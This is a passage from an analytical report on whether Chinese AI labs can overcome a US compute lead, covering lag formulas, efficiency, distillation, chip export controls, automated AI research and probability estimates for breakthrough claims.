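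Percentages can make the gaps between models look smaller than they are. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Stanford report in which Anthropic's top model was just 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores only about 3% higher than the Qwen3 model of July 2025, despite using 14 times as much training compute.

### The lag that compute alone would predict

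A gap of seven months seems too small for a competitor with a seventh or a tenth of the compute, but the frontier moves so quickly that a large ratio of compute is equivalent to a short time. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, both sides' effective compute grows g-fold a year, and the follower gets every new method at once. The follower then reaches each level of capability L years after the leader, where

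L = ln R / ln g

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, on the estimate used earlier. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a common estimate, g is about 12. A follower with a tenth of the compute would then trail by 11 months, even with no special advantage.

The last column below shows the help, as a multiple of compute, that the follower must be getting if it trails by only seven months. This includes better algorithms, distillation and anything else that helps the follower more than the leader.

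| Leader's compute advantage | Expected lag without extra help | Help implied by a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 9 months | 1.6-fold |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 2.3-fold |
| 15-fold | 13 months | 3.5-fold |

These figures are rough. If growth were slower, say sixfold a year, a tenfold deficit would predict a lag of 15 months, and the implied help would rise to 3.5-fold. The implied help would also be larger if new methods work better at large scale, as the Transformer did. But none of these cases implies that Chinese labs have offset the whole deficit.

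The formula also implies that a lag can shrink even if the follower makes no relative progress. If AI advanced twice as fast, a constant tenfold gap would mean a lag of five or six months instead of 11. This may account for some of the recent narrowing in hacking ability, because AISI saw some of its largest jumps on long hacking tasks in spring 2026.

If compute explains nearly all of the lag, and Azhar and Petrovic are right that the national compute gap grew from threefold to eightfold, the lag should have risen from about five months to ten. Test results show no such rise. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much, which would explain why. If the gap did grow, Chinese labs must have become better at making up for their deficit.

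### Superior efficiency

Azhar and Petrovic favor efficiency as the explanation. They estimate that Chinese labs had about as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American labs had in mid-2023. If more compute were the only way to improve a model, Chinese labs should have been at least two years behind. Since the actual lag was six to eight months, they conclude that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as the standard scaling law predicts.

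This claim is weaker than it sounds because the prediction assumes that training efficiency stayed constant after 2023, which was not true anywhere. If methods available to everyone improved threefold a year, a four- to sevenfold gain would take only 15 to 21 months, less than the 30 months from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. So even if the estimate is right, Chinese labs may have been no more efficient than American labs at the same date.

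Comparing models from the same period is a better test, and it gives some support to the efficiency explanation. R1 used roughly one ninetieth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later, and scored about the same. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in the summer of 2025, was trained with about as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3 and scored 139.6, compared with 145.3 for Qwen3.

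Neither case is conclusive. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 was inefficient for its size, and OpenAI designed its open model to run on a single chip rather than to score as high as possible. Qwen3 may also owe some of its score to distillation. American labs also differ from one another almost as much. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 used about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute but scored higher.

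Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese labs concentrate on efficiency partly because they have limited access to large-scale compute and capital. Azhar and Petrovic compare the labs with Toyota, which developed its lean factories when steel and capital were scarce. Several of the labs the two visited accept a change to a model only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%.

Such gains are hard to keep from richer rivals. DeepSeek published its compressed attention, and other Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Zhipu, adopted it, but American labs could read the same paper. Publishing helps Chinese labs catch up with one another and also makes it hard for any of them to gain a private advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

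Low prices are not good evidence of efficient training. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged 28 times as much for Claude Opus 4.6, which performed similarly on some tests. The difference reflects running costs and profit margins, as well as many Chinese companies' attempts to win customers by charging less.

### Distillation

American officials prefer another explanation, that Chinese companies copied American capabilities by distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of this in a February 2026 memo, which Yusuf Mahmood described in testimony to Congress. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

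The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through resellers that hid who was asking. They call such distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and say DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it omits the cost of this data. Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to its own science and technology.

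The section on DeepSeek has a serious problem with dates. The agencies name 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1, which shook the stock market in January 2025. Those models cannot have contributed to the original R1, though some might have contributed to later versions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the stated period had ended.

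The accusation against Moonshot fits the timeline better. The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. The public part of their case is mostly assertion, however, and includes no estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the American data.

Evidence from China suggests that distilling American models has a more than trivial effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. If Z.AI could easily replace American outputs, those safeguards should not have delayed the release.

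### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese labs may also have more compute than a count of chips inside China suggests. Until November 2026 they could legally rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, and smuggling added more. Trade data described in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) suggest that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, which would be about 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

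A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license before data centers abroad can supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. The department also added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers, to its trade blacklist.

The two Rhodium Group scenarios show roughly how much these sources matter. The projected compute gap for 2027 is sevenfold under the more permissive policy and twelvefold under strict enforcement. If US compute is the same in both, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40% less compute.

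Access to American chips reduces the compute deficit, so any success it brings should not be credited to algorithmic shortcuts. An analyst who counts only the chips in China will attribute gains from computing power in a Malaysian data center to Chinese researchers' efficiency.

### Three routes for a lab with less compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that a lab probably can't make up for a tenfold compute deficit, even if it invents better methods, copies the leaders' methods and trains on the outputs of the leaders' models. An approach closes the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

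Of these routes, only inventing better methods could put a follower ahead. A lab with little compute has an incentive to try risky ideas, and a failed run costs it less. But richer labs can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Companies with plenty of compute also developed most of the field's major innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models.

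Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models. This is some evidence that a shortage of chips may not prevent a Chinese lab from having the next important idea. To hold on to any advantage from that idea, the lab would still have to keep it secret, and most Chinese labs publish their research.

Copying lets a follower avoid dead ends. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not eliminated most of the compute needed for research. Leaders also copy from followers. Even a follower that understood a leader's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep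 working during that time.

Distillation is the shortcut that most clearly favors followers, and it requires surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation is equivalent to having several times as much compute. The reduction in compute was far larger on one mathematics test but only severalfold on a harder science test, so a single benchmark can greatly exaggerate the benefit.

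Distillation has limits. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. A distilled model may do well on familiar tests and poorly elsewhere, and it usually needs its own training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. American labs can also keep their best models private so that rivals can't distill them.

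The formula for the lag allows a rough check of Epoch AI's conclusion. If distillation helps as much as having three to five times the compute, and the other two routes help both sides equally, a tenfold deficit shrinks to between two- and threefold, which means a lag of three to six months. Adding three months for the follower's training run gives six to nine months, about what the tests have found. The inputs are too uncertain for this to prove much, but a large secret advantage in Chinese algorithms isn't needed to explain the observed lag.

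Epoch AI's argument is less convincing for a single capability than for the frontier as a whole. A lab that cares only about mathematics or hacking can concentrate its distillation there and may cut the compute it needs by far more than tenfold. Epoch AI also accepts that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn its conclusion. DeepSeek's V3 shows that a tenfold compute deficit is not always decisive against a particular rival, at least when that rival has fallen behind the best methods, which is less likely to be true of the leading lab.

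### Moonshot's expected delays

The new restrictions on renting chips offer some evidence of how much Chinese labs depend on rented computing. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The restrictions could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

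If Moonshot's interval doubled, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six, so it would trail the frontier by about three more months on average. The formula gives a similar answer for China as a whole, where going from a sixfold to a twelvefold gap should add a little over three months to the lag.

The report is a forecast from unnamed sources, and Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate the harm, such as lowering customers' expectations. But it is consistent with what their leaders have said for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. At every lab Azhar and Petrovic visited, researchers said they did not have enough compute.

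Labs can partly adapt to a compute shortage. On November 23 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models with two to three trillion. If so, the new design cuts model size by a factor of three or four, though it does not necessarily cut training compute by as much. That helps a company waiting for chips, but it is far from enough to offset a twelvefold compute gap.

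### Evidence that would count against compute

A lag of seven months is roughly what a compute deficit should produce in a field that moves this fast, given some help from distillation. The short lag therefore doesn't show that chips no longer decide who leads, though people often cite it as proof. The side with more compute has held first place on Epoch AI's index throughout the same period.

The export rule is close to an experiment. If it doubles the compute gap and the lag is still about seven months in 2028, compute matters less than the formula implies. The effect will not be visible immediately, because labs will first release models they trained before the rule. Even then, an increase of three months may be hard to detect against a historical range of four to 14 months, so an analyst would need to average over several models and several kinds of test. Better safeguards against distillation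 will complicate the result, since they should also lengthen the lag.

A Chinese model that did something no American model could do would be far stronger evidence. The test questions would have to be private, so that neither side could train on them, and the lead would have to last for a period chosen in advance. Even then, the size of the training run should be checked first, because a Chinese company that put most of its chips, including rented ones, into one very large model could pass an American rival that had more chips overall, much as OpenAI once passed Google.

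## Reasons the past rate may not hold

Base rates for overturned compute leads come from decades in which people did nearly all the research and published much of it. The AI cases also mostly involve improvements to one architecture. An analyst who applies those rates to the next ten years assumes that these conditions will hold. Some have already changed, though not always in ways that help the competitor with less compute.

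### The brain as proof of a better method

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns to speak from far less language than any AI model. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of one H100, would more likely than not be enough to match the brain with the right software. At that rate, a brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 times as many.

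Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 10²² to 10²⁶ operations over 30 years. The brain would be no more efficient than GPT-5 at the top of that range, but at the bottom, a laboratory that found the brain's method could match it with a few H100s running for a month or two.

Steven Byrnes, who studies what neuroscience implies for AI safety, expects somebody to find such a method. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the brain learns very different skills with a fairly simple core method that language models do not use. He thinks that once researchers get this method to work at all, they could go from unimpressive results to superhuman AI with little further research and little compute.

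The slow improvement of language models seems to count against this. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that, apart from a well-configured Transformer, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Contrary to most readers, he argues that if researchers get close to a method's limit soon after discovering it, we should expect small gains within the old method, and a new one would also mature quickly. He does not consider the slow improvement strong evidence either way, and he has no experience training language models.

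If Byrnes is right, the first two of the three conditions become much easier to meet. A 66-fold gain would exceed a tenfold compute lead, and testing a method that needs so little compute would not require an enormous training run.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews several related arguments and finds none compelling. One is that a small change to an AI system might make a huge difference, because humans achieve far more than other apes despite the small evolutionary distance. According to the review, however, evolution was not selecting for the things humans are good at, such as physics. Human success may also owe more to sharing ideas through language than to individual intelligence. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, but few of the many simple things people have invented caused large jumps.

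These replies weaken the case for a sudden leap in capability more than the case for a large saving in compute. The brain learns from little data and power, so better methods than today's probably exist, but this doesn't help predict when anyone will find one. Researchers have had the brain as an example throughout the history of AI and have not yet worked out how it learns.

A rich laboratory could also adopt the new method, and low compute requirements would make that easier. Suppose a human-level system ran on a single chip and the inventor had 10,000 chips. A leader with 100,000 could run ten times as many copies as soon as it learned the method. To stay ahead, the inventor would have to keep the method secret or gain an irreversible advantage first. The second is more plausible than usual in Byrnes's scenario, because he expects the step from an obscure result to a very powerful system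 to be short. The third condition could therefore become easier or harder to meet, depending on whether the leader hears of the idea before or after that step.

### Chinese research outside scaling

Some analysts think China is the most likely source of an alternative to large language models. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have followed Chinese AI research for years, largely through Chinese-language publications. Their *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025) describes prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI. The Chinese state supports several other approaches, including systems modeled on the brain and systems that learn by acting in a physical or simulated world. Hannas and colleagues warn that Western companies have invested heavily in language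 models and may struggle to switch if those models fall short.

Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and wants to build systems that learn many tasks from little data.

A country that pursues several approaches to AI has more chances to find one that needs few chips, and a shortage of chips gives it more reason to look. But CSET's evidence is more about aims and funding than results. In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced SpikingBrain, a brain-inspired language model that reportedly needed about 2% of the usual training data. Its developers had started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so most of the training had already happened. Western researchers are exploring alternatives too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in 2025 to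 build systems that learn how the physical world works.

The Chinese work mainly raises the chance that a large gain first appears outside the leading American laboratories, which makes the second condition more likely to be met. It has less effect on the third, because Chinese scientists published the research. That is how CSET could study it, and American companies can read the same papers if they employ people who know where to look.

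### AI systems as researchers

In 2018 AI Impacts also considered whether AI would speed up its own development. It said that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast enough to dominate anything, though measurements pointing to very fast growth could change its view. Some measurements now exist, but they cover only a short period.

Staff of the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the summer and fall of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing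 the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But developers also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute as they become more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, a laboratory that cannot buy more chips will get much less of the speedup.

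OpenAI's evidence in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) concerns tasks rather than overall progress. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate rather than from better models.

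Agents are still much better at some parts of the work than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. When OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra in interviews, they credited those ideas to people. For the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining. This is only an anecdote, but insights of this kind could become shortcuts.

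If AI systems can produce such ideas, they will probably find more shortcuts each year, and the historical rate will be too low. Developers with more chips will benefit more, because the AI systems doing the research need chips to run on. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, a hundred researchers would take 23 days to use $5.6 million worth, the quoted cost of DeepSeek-V3's training run.

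Tadepalli uses a simple formula, proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that shows how automation could increase the advantage of having more compute:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose two laboratories have equally large and able staffs, but one has ten times as much research compute. As long as people do the research, the laboratory with more compute improves its software 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers is proportional to compute, that laboratory also has ten times the labor and improves its software ten times as fast. Tenfold is probably too high, since many copies of one model would tend to have the same ideas, but automating research would very likely still increase the advantage of having more compute.

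Economists disagree about how well extra researchers can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this with two models. In the first, labor and compute are good substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding one helps little without adding the other. The second result is bad for a laboratory short of chips, because its AI researchers would have to wait for experiments. The first would let the laboratory replace large runs with clever analysis, but the AI doing that analysis also uses compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments but still treats the supply of AI research as physical compute multiplied by efficiency. A laboratory with less compute would therefore need more efficient AI researchers to keep up.

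Followers can still rent American models, or download open ones, and use them as researchers. This could narrow the gap in research skill, though the leaders may have better models that they do not sell. It would not narrow the gap in the number of AI researchers each side can run.

Automated research therefore makes the second condition easier to meet, because large gains should appear more often. It makes the third harder to meet, because a leader with many AI researchers can rediscover a follower's method or reconstruct it from hints. It also helps the leader with the first condition, since the leader has the compute to check at large scale which gains are real. On balance, automated research seems more likely to protect compute leads than to overturn them.

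### Clustered discoveries in cryptography

AI-made discoveries can arrive unevenly, as they did in autumn 2026. Early in November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA encryption within weeks. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record reported that week that American officials were urging a faster move to newer standards in response to reports of further, unpublished weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

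The immediate consequences were modest. In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the lattice attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organizations to continue switching to those standards. NIST, which sets the standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them. US officials also saw no immediate and widespread threat from the unpublished weaknesses.

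Several notable results in one field within about a month suggest a common cause, probably that models had become good enough to make progress on many open problems at once. In that case, discoveries do not occur independently at a steady yearly rate. A long quiet period would be weak evidence that the next year will be quiet, and one real breakthrough should raise an analyst's estimate of the chance that others will follow soon.

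A similar burst is possible in AI training methods, but it would be slower to confirm. Computers can check proofs in cryptography, and had checked Anthropic's. Nobody can prove that a new architecture will keep its gain at frontier scale, so someone has to test it with a large training run. The laboratories that made the cryptographic discoveries also had some of the most compute, as one would expect if automated research favors whoever can run the most of it.

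### Diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a lead in compute will buy less and less. Their "meek" models are those whose developers have a small, fixed budget. The argument starts from a formula for how well a language model predicts text after training with C operations:

loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The first term is the avoidable loss. The table applies the formula to a tenfold compute lead at two scales.

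| Follower's and leader's compute (FLOP) | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ and 10²¹ | 0.850 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.043 |

The same tenfold lead is worth only a sixth as much at the larger scale. The researchers also model a case in which the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year while the follower's stays at $1,000, and both benefit from better algorithms and cheaper chips. The gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then shrinks, although the ratio of compute keeps growing. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap starts to shrink after about ten years.

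The result depends heavily on how capability is measured. In both rows of the table, the leader's avoidable loss is 70% of the follower's, so by that ratio the tenfold lead gives the same advantage at every scale.

Percentage differences in avoidable loss matter for long tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by an overlapping group of researchers, considers a task that a model completes only if every step succeeds. Suppose the follower's model fails at one step in 1,000, so it completes a task of about 690 steps half the time. If errors fall in proportion to avoidable loss, the leader's model fails at 0.7 steps in 1,000 and can complete about 990 steps at the same success rate. The two models differ by 0.03 percentage points on a single step, which few tests would detect, but the leader's model can do tasks that are over 40% longer.

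The paper proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which rises only from 3.8 to 4.1 as compute increases a millionfold from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶. Measures such as the length of task a model can complete grow much faster, so a leader that keeps outspending its rivals keeps its advantage on those measures.

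The data that Gundlach and colleagues collected in 2025 are mixed. Models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had come closer to the best models on a knowledge test, which mostly shows that running a good model had become cheaper. When the researchers used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow. They also doubt that their formula applies to AI that learns new skills by trial and error instead of imitating human text, or to contests in which a small edge decides who wins.

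Diminishing returns reduce the value of being ahead, at least for tasks with a ceiling, but they do not change the order of the competitors, so the second condition is unaffected. Where a lead matters less, an advantage unrelated to scale, such as exclusive data about one industry, might decide which model customers prefer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* implies that if a capability becomes dangerous above some threshold, export controls on chips can delay a rival from reaching that threshold but not stop it permanently.

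### Secret methods and unreleased models

A follower has to keep its method private to overturn a lead, which is the third condition. Greater secrecy in the field would seem to help followers do this, but also to help leaders protect their own discoveries.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the follower learns the leader's methods after a delay of d years. The follower's methods are then worse by a factor of 3^d, and its true disadvantage is

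compute lead × 3^d

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, a six-month delay raises the follower's disadvantage to about 17-fold, and a one-year delay raises it to 30-fold. The follower's private gain would have to exceed that larger disadvantage, so the leader's secrecy makes the second condition harder to meet.

Leading companies clearly think their methods are worth hiding. Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's assessment, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that confidential details could help competitors progress faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, it credited much of the model's improvement to human research but declined to give details.

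Unreleased models also hide the leader's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the company's internal models are included. Nearly every estimate of how far Chinese laboratories trail relies on public models, so the true lag may be longer than seven months.

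If leaders keep their strongest models for internal use, followers will also lose most of the benefit of distillation at the frontier, although they can still distill the models that leaders sell.

Algorithmic secrets eventually leak, or rivals rediscover them. Automated research may shorten the delay, because a laboratory that knows a result is possible can set thousands of agents to look for it. The leader would have more agents than the follower, so it would uncover the follower's secrets faster than the follower could uncover its own.

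Chinese laboratories could also stop publishing their methods. A sudden drop in technical papers from a laboratory that had been making rapid progress would deserve analysts' attention. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly disclose how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute. These figures would not reveal the methods, but they would help outsiders judge who leads. Without the figures, outsiders could see a Chinese model at the top of a public ranking and not know that an American company was already using a stronger one internally.

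## How to turn a breakthrough claim into a probability

To turn a breakthrough claim into a probability, an analyst can start from a base rate, estimate the chance that the claim meets each of the three conditions, and adjust for the evidence behind it. How much to trust the result depends partly on experts' past record of forecasting technology.

### The record of technology forecasts

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The sources included a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged how many predictions had come true, giving partial credit for those that were half right. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for predictions about sensing, computing and communications and 0.65 for those about weapons,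 protection and vehicles.

These scores are encouraging, but the test was lenient. A prediction counted as true if any advanced country had a qualified prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. An earlier study that Kott and Perconti cite required forecasters to get the date roughly right, and only 14% of its long-range forecasts succeeded. The scores also leave out important technologies that the writers failed to predict, so a writer could have scored perfectly by predicting only obvious things. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation.

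Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four tests. Experts gave it 24.6%. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving 5 of 15 problems.

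The pattern continued in 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey was over. The largest miss may be in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI apparently solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

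Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, later revised to 75%. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster expected a score of 88% on a well-known coding test, but the best model reached 81%.

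None of this shows that overturned leads are also more likely than experts think. Most of these forecasts were about how good the best AI would be, and the best AI can improve quickly while the same companies stay in front. Whether a leader can copy a method in time also depends on hiring, secrecy and government policy. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who have forecast AI's technical progress well have done much worse at forecasting politics and geopolitics.

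In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. An analyst should therefore start by assuming that the leader stays ahead, and ask several colleagues for independent estimates before discussing the claim with them.

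AI forecasting systems can now also provide a cheap second opinion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The questions resolved within months, so the result provides little evidence about how the two groups compare on rare events years away.

### Reference classes and zero successes

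A good reference class consists of past claims that resemble the new one in the features that determine success, such as how much of the AI system the method replaces and whether anyone has tested it in a large model. A class narrow enough to be relevant usually contains few cases. Seven architectures have been announced since 2020 and none overturned a lead, but they are not fully independent, so they count as fewer than seven trials.

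Suppose an analyst finds 20 comparable claims and none succeeded. The observed rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that success is impossible. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this exact bound for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which here is 3/20, or 15%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, but at 20 the error is only about one percentage point.

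Both figures are upper bounds, and an analyst who needs a best estimate can use a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior, which expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the cases, and updates it. A convenient prior treats that belief as if the analyst had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After n more failures, the estimated rate is

a / (a + b + n)

With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, a and b are both 1. The estimate after 20 failures is then 1/22, or 4.5%. The statistician Agresti traces this formula to Laplace.

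| Method | Result for no successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| Rule of three, upper 95% bound | 15% |
| Exact upper 95% bound | 13.9% |
| Uniform prior, upper 95% bound | 13.3% |
| Uniform prior, best estimate | 4.5% |
| Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), best estimate | 2.4% |
| Prior of 1 success in 100, best estimate | 0.8% |

The best estimates differ more than fivefold because 20 failures contain little information about a rare event. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) favors the uniform prior among those meant to express ignorance. But *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that such a prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which is often absurd. Nobody thinks that most announced breakthroughs overturn a compute lead, so the prior of 1 in 100 is more sensible here, though the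 100 is a guess.

Winkler and colleagues also explain why analysts should not use the upper bound in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The test had no known false positives, so the chance that she was ill depended on an estimate of how often it might produce one. That chance came out below 2% with the rule of three's upper bound and about 5% with the Bayesian best estimate, so the bound that was meant to be cautious made the danger look smaller. An analyst who multiplies several probabilities should therefore use a best estimate for each and show the uncertainty separately.

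### Multiplying the three conditions

Splitting the question into the three conditions lets the analyst use evidence from controlled experiments as well as the few complete case histories. The chance that one claim overturns a lead is the product of:

- the chance that the gain holds at frontier scale,
- the chance that it exceeds the compute lead, if it holds,
- the chance that the leader cannot adopt it before it matters, if the gain is both real and large enough.

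For a tenfold lead, take illustrative values of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3:

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%

All three inputs are assumptions, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Condition | Assumed chance | Plausible range | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds at frontier scale | 0.2 | 0.05–0.3 | One of 19 Transformer changes survived at 3 billion parameters; large labs absorbed two of seven announced architectures |
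| Exceeds a tenfold lead | 0.05 | 0.03–0.1 | One to three of 36 innovations in leading models |
| Leader cannot adopt it in time | 0.3 | 0.1–0.5 | Google acquired AlexNet's team in five months; rivals built reasoning models within months |

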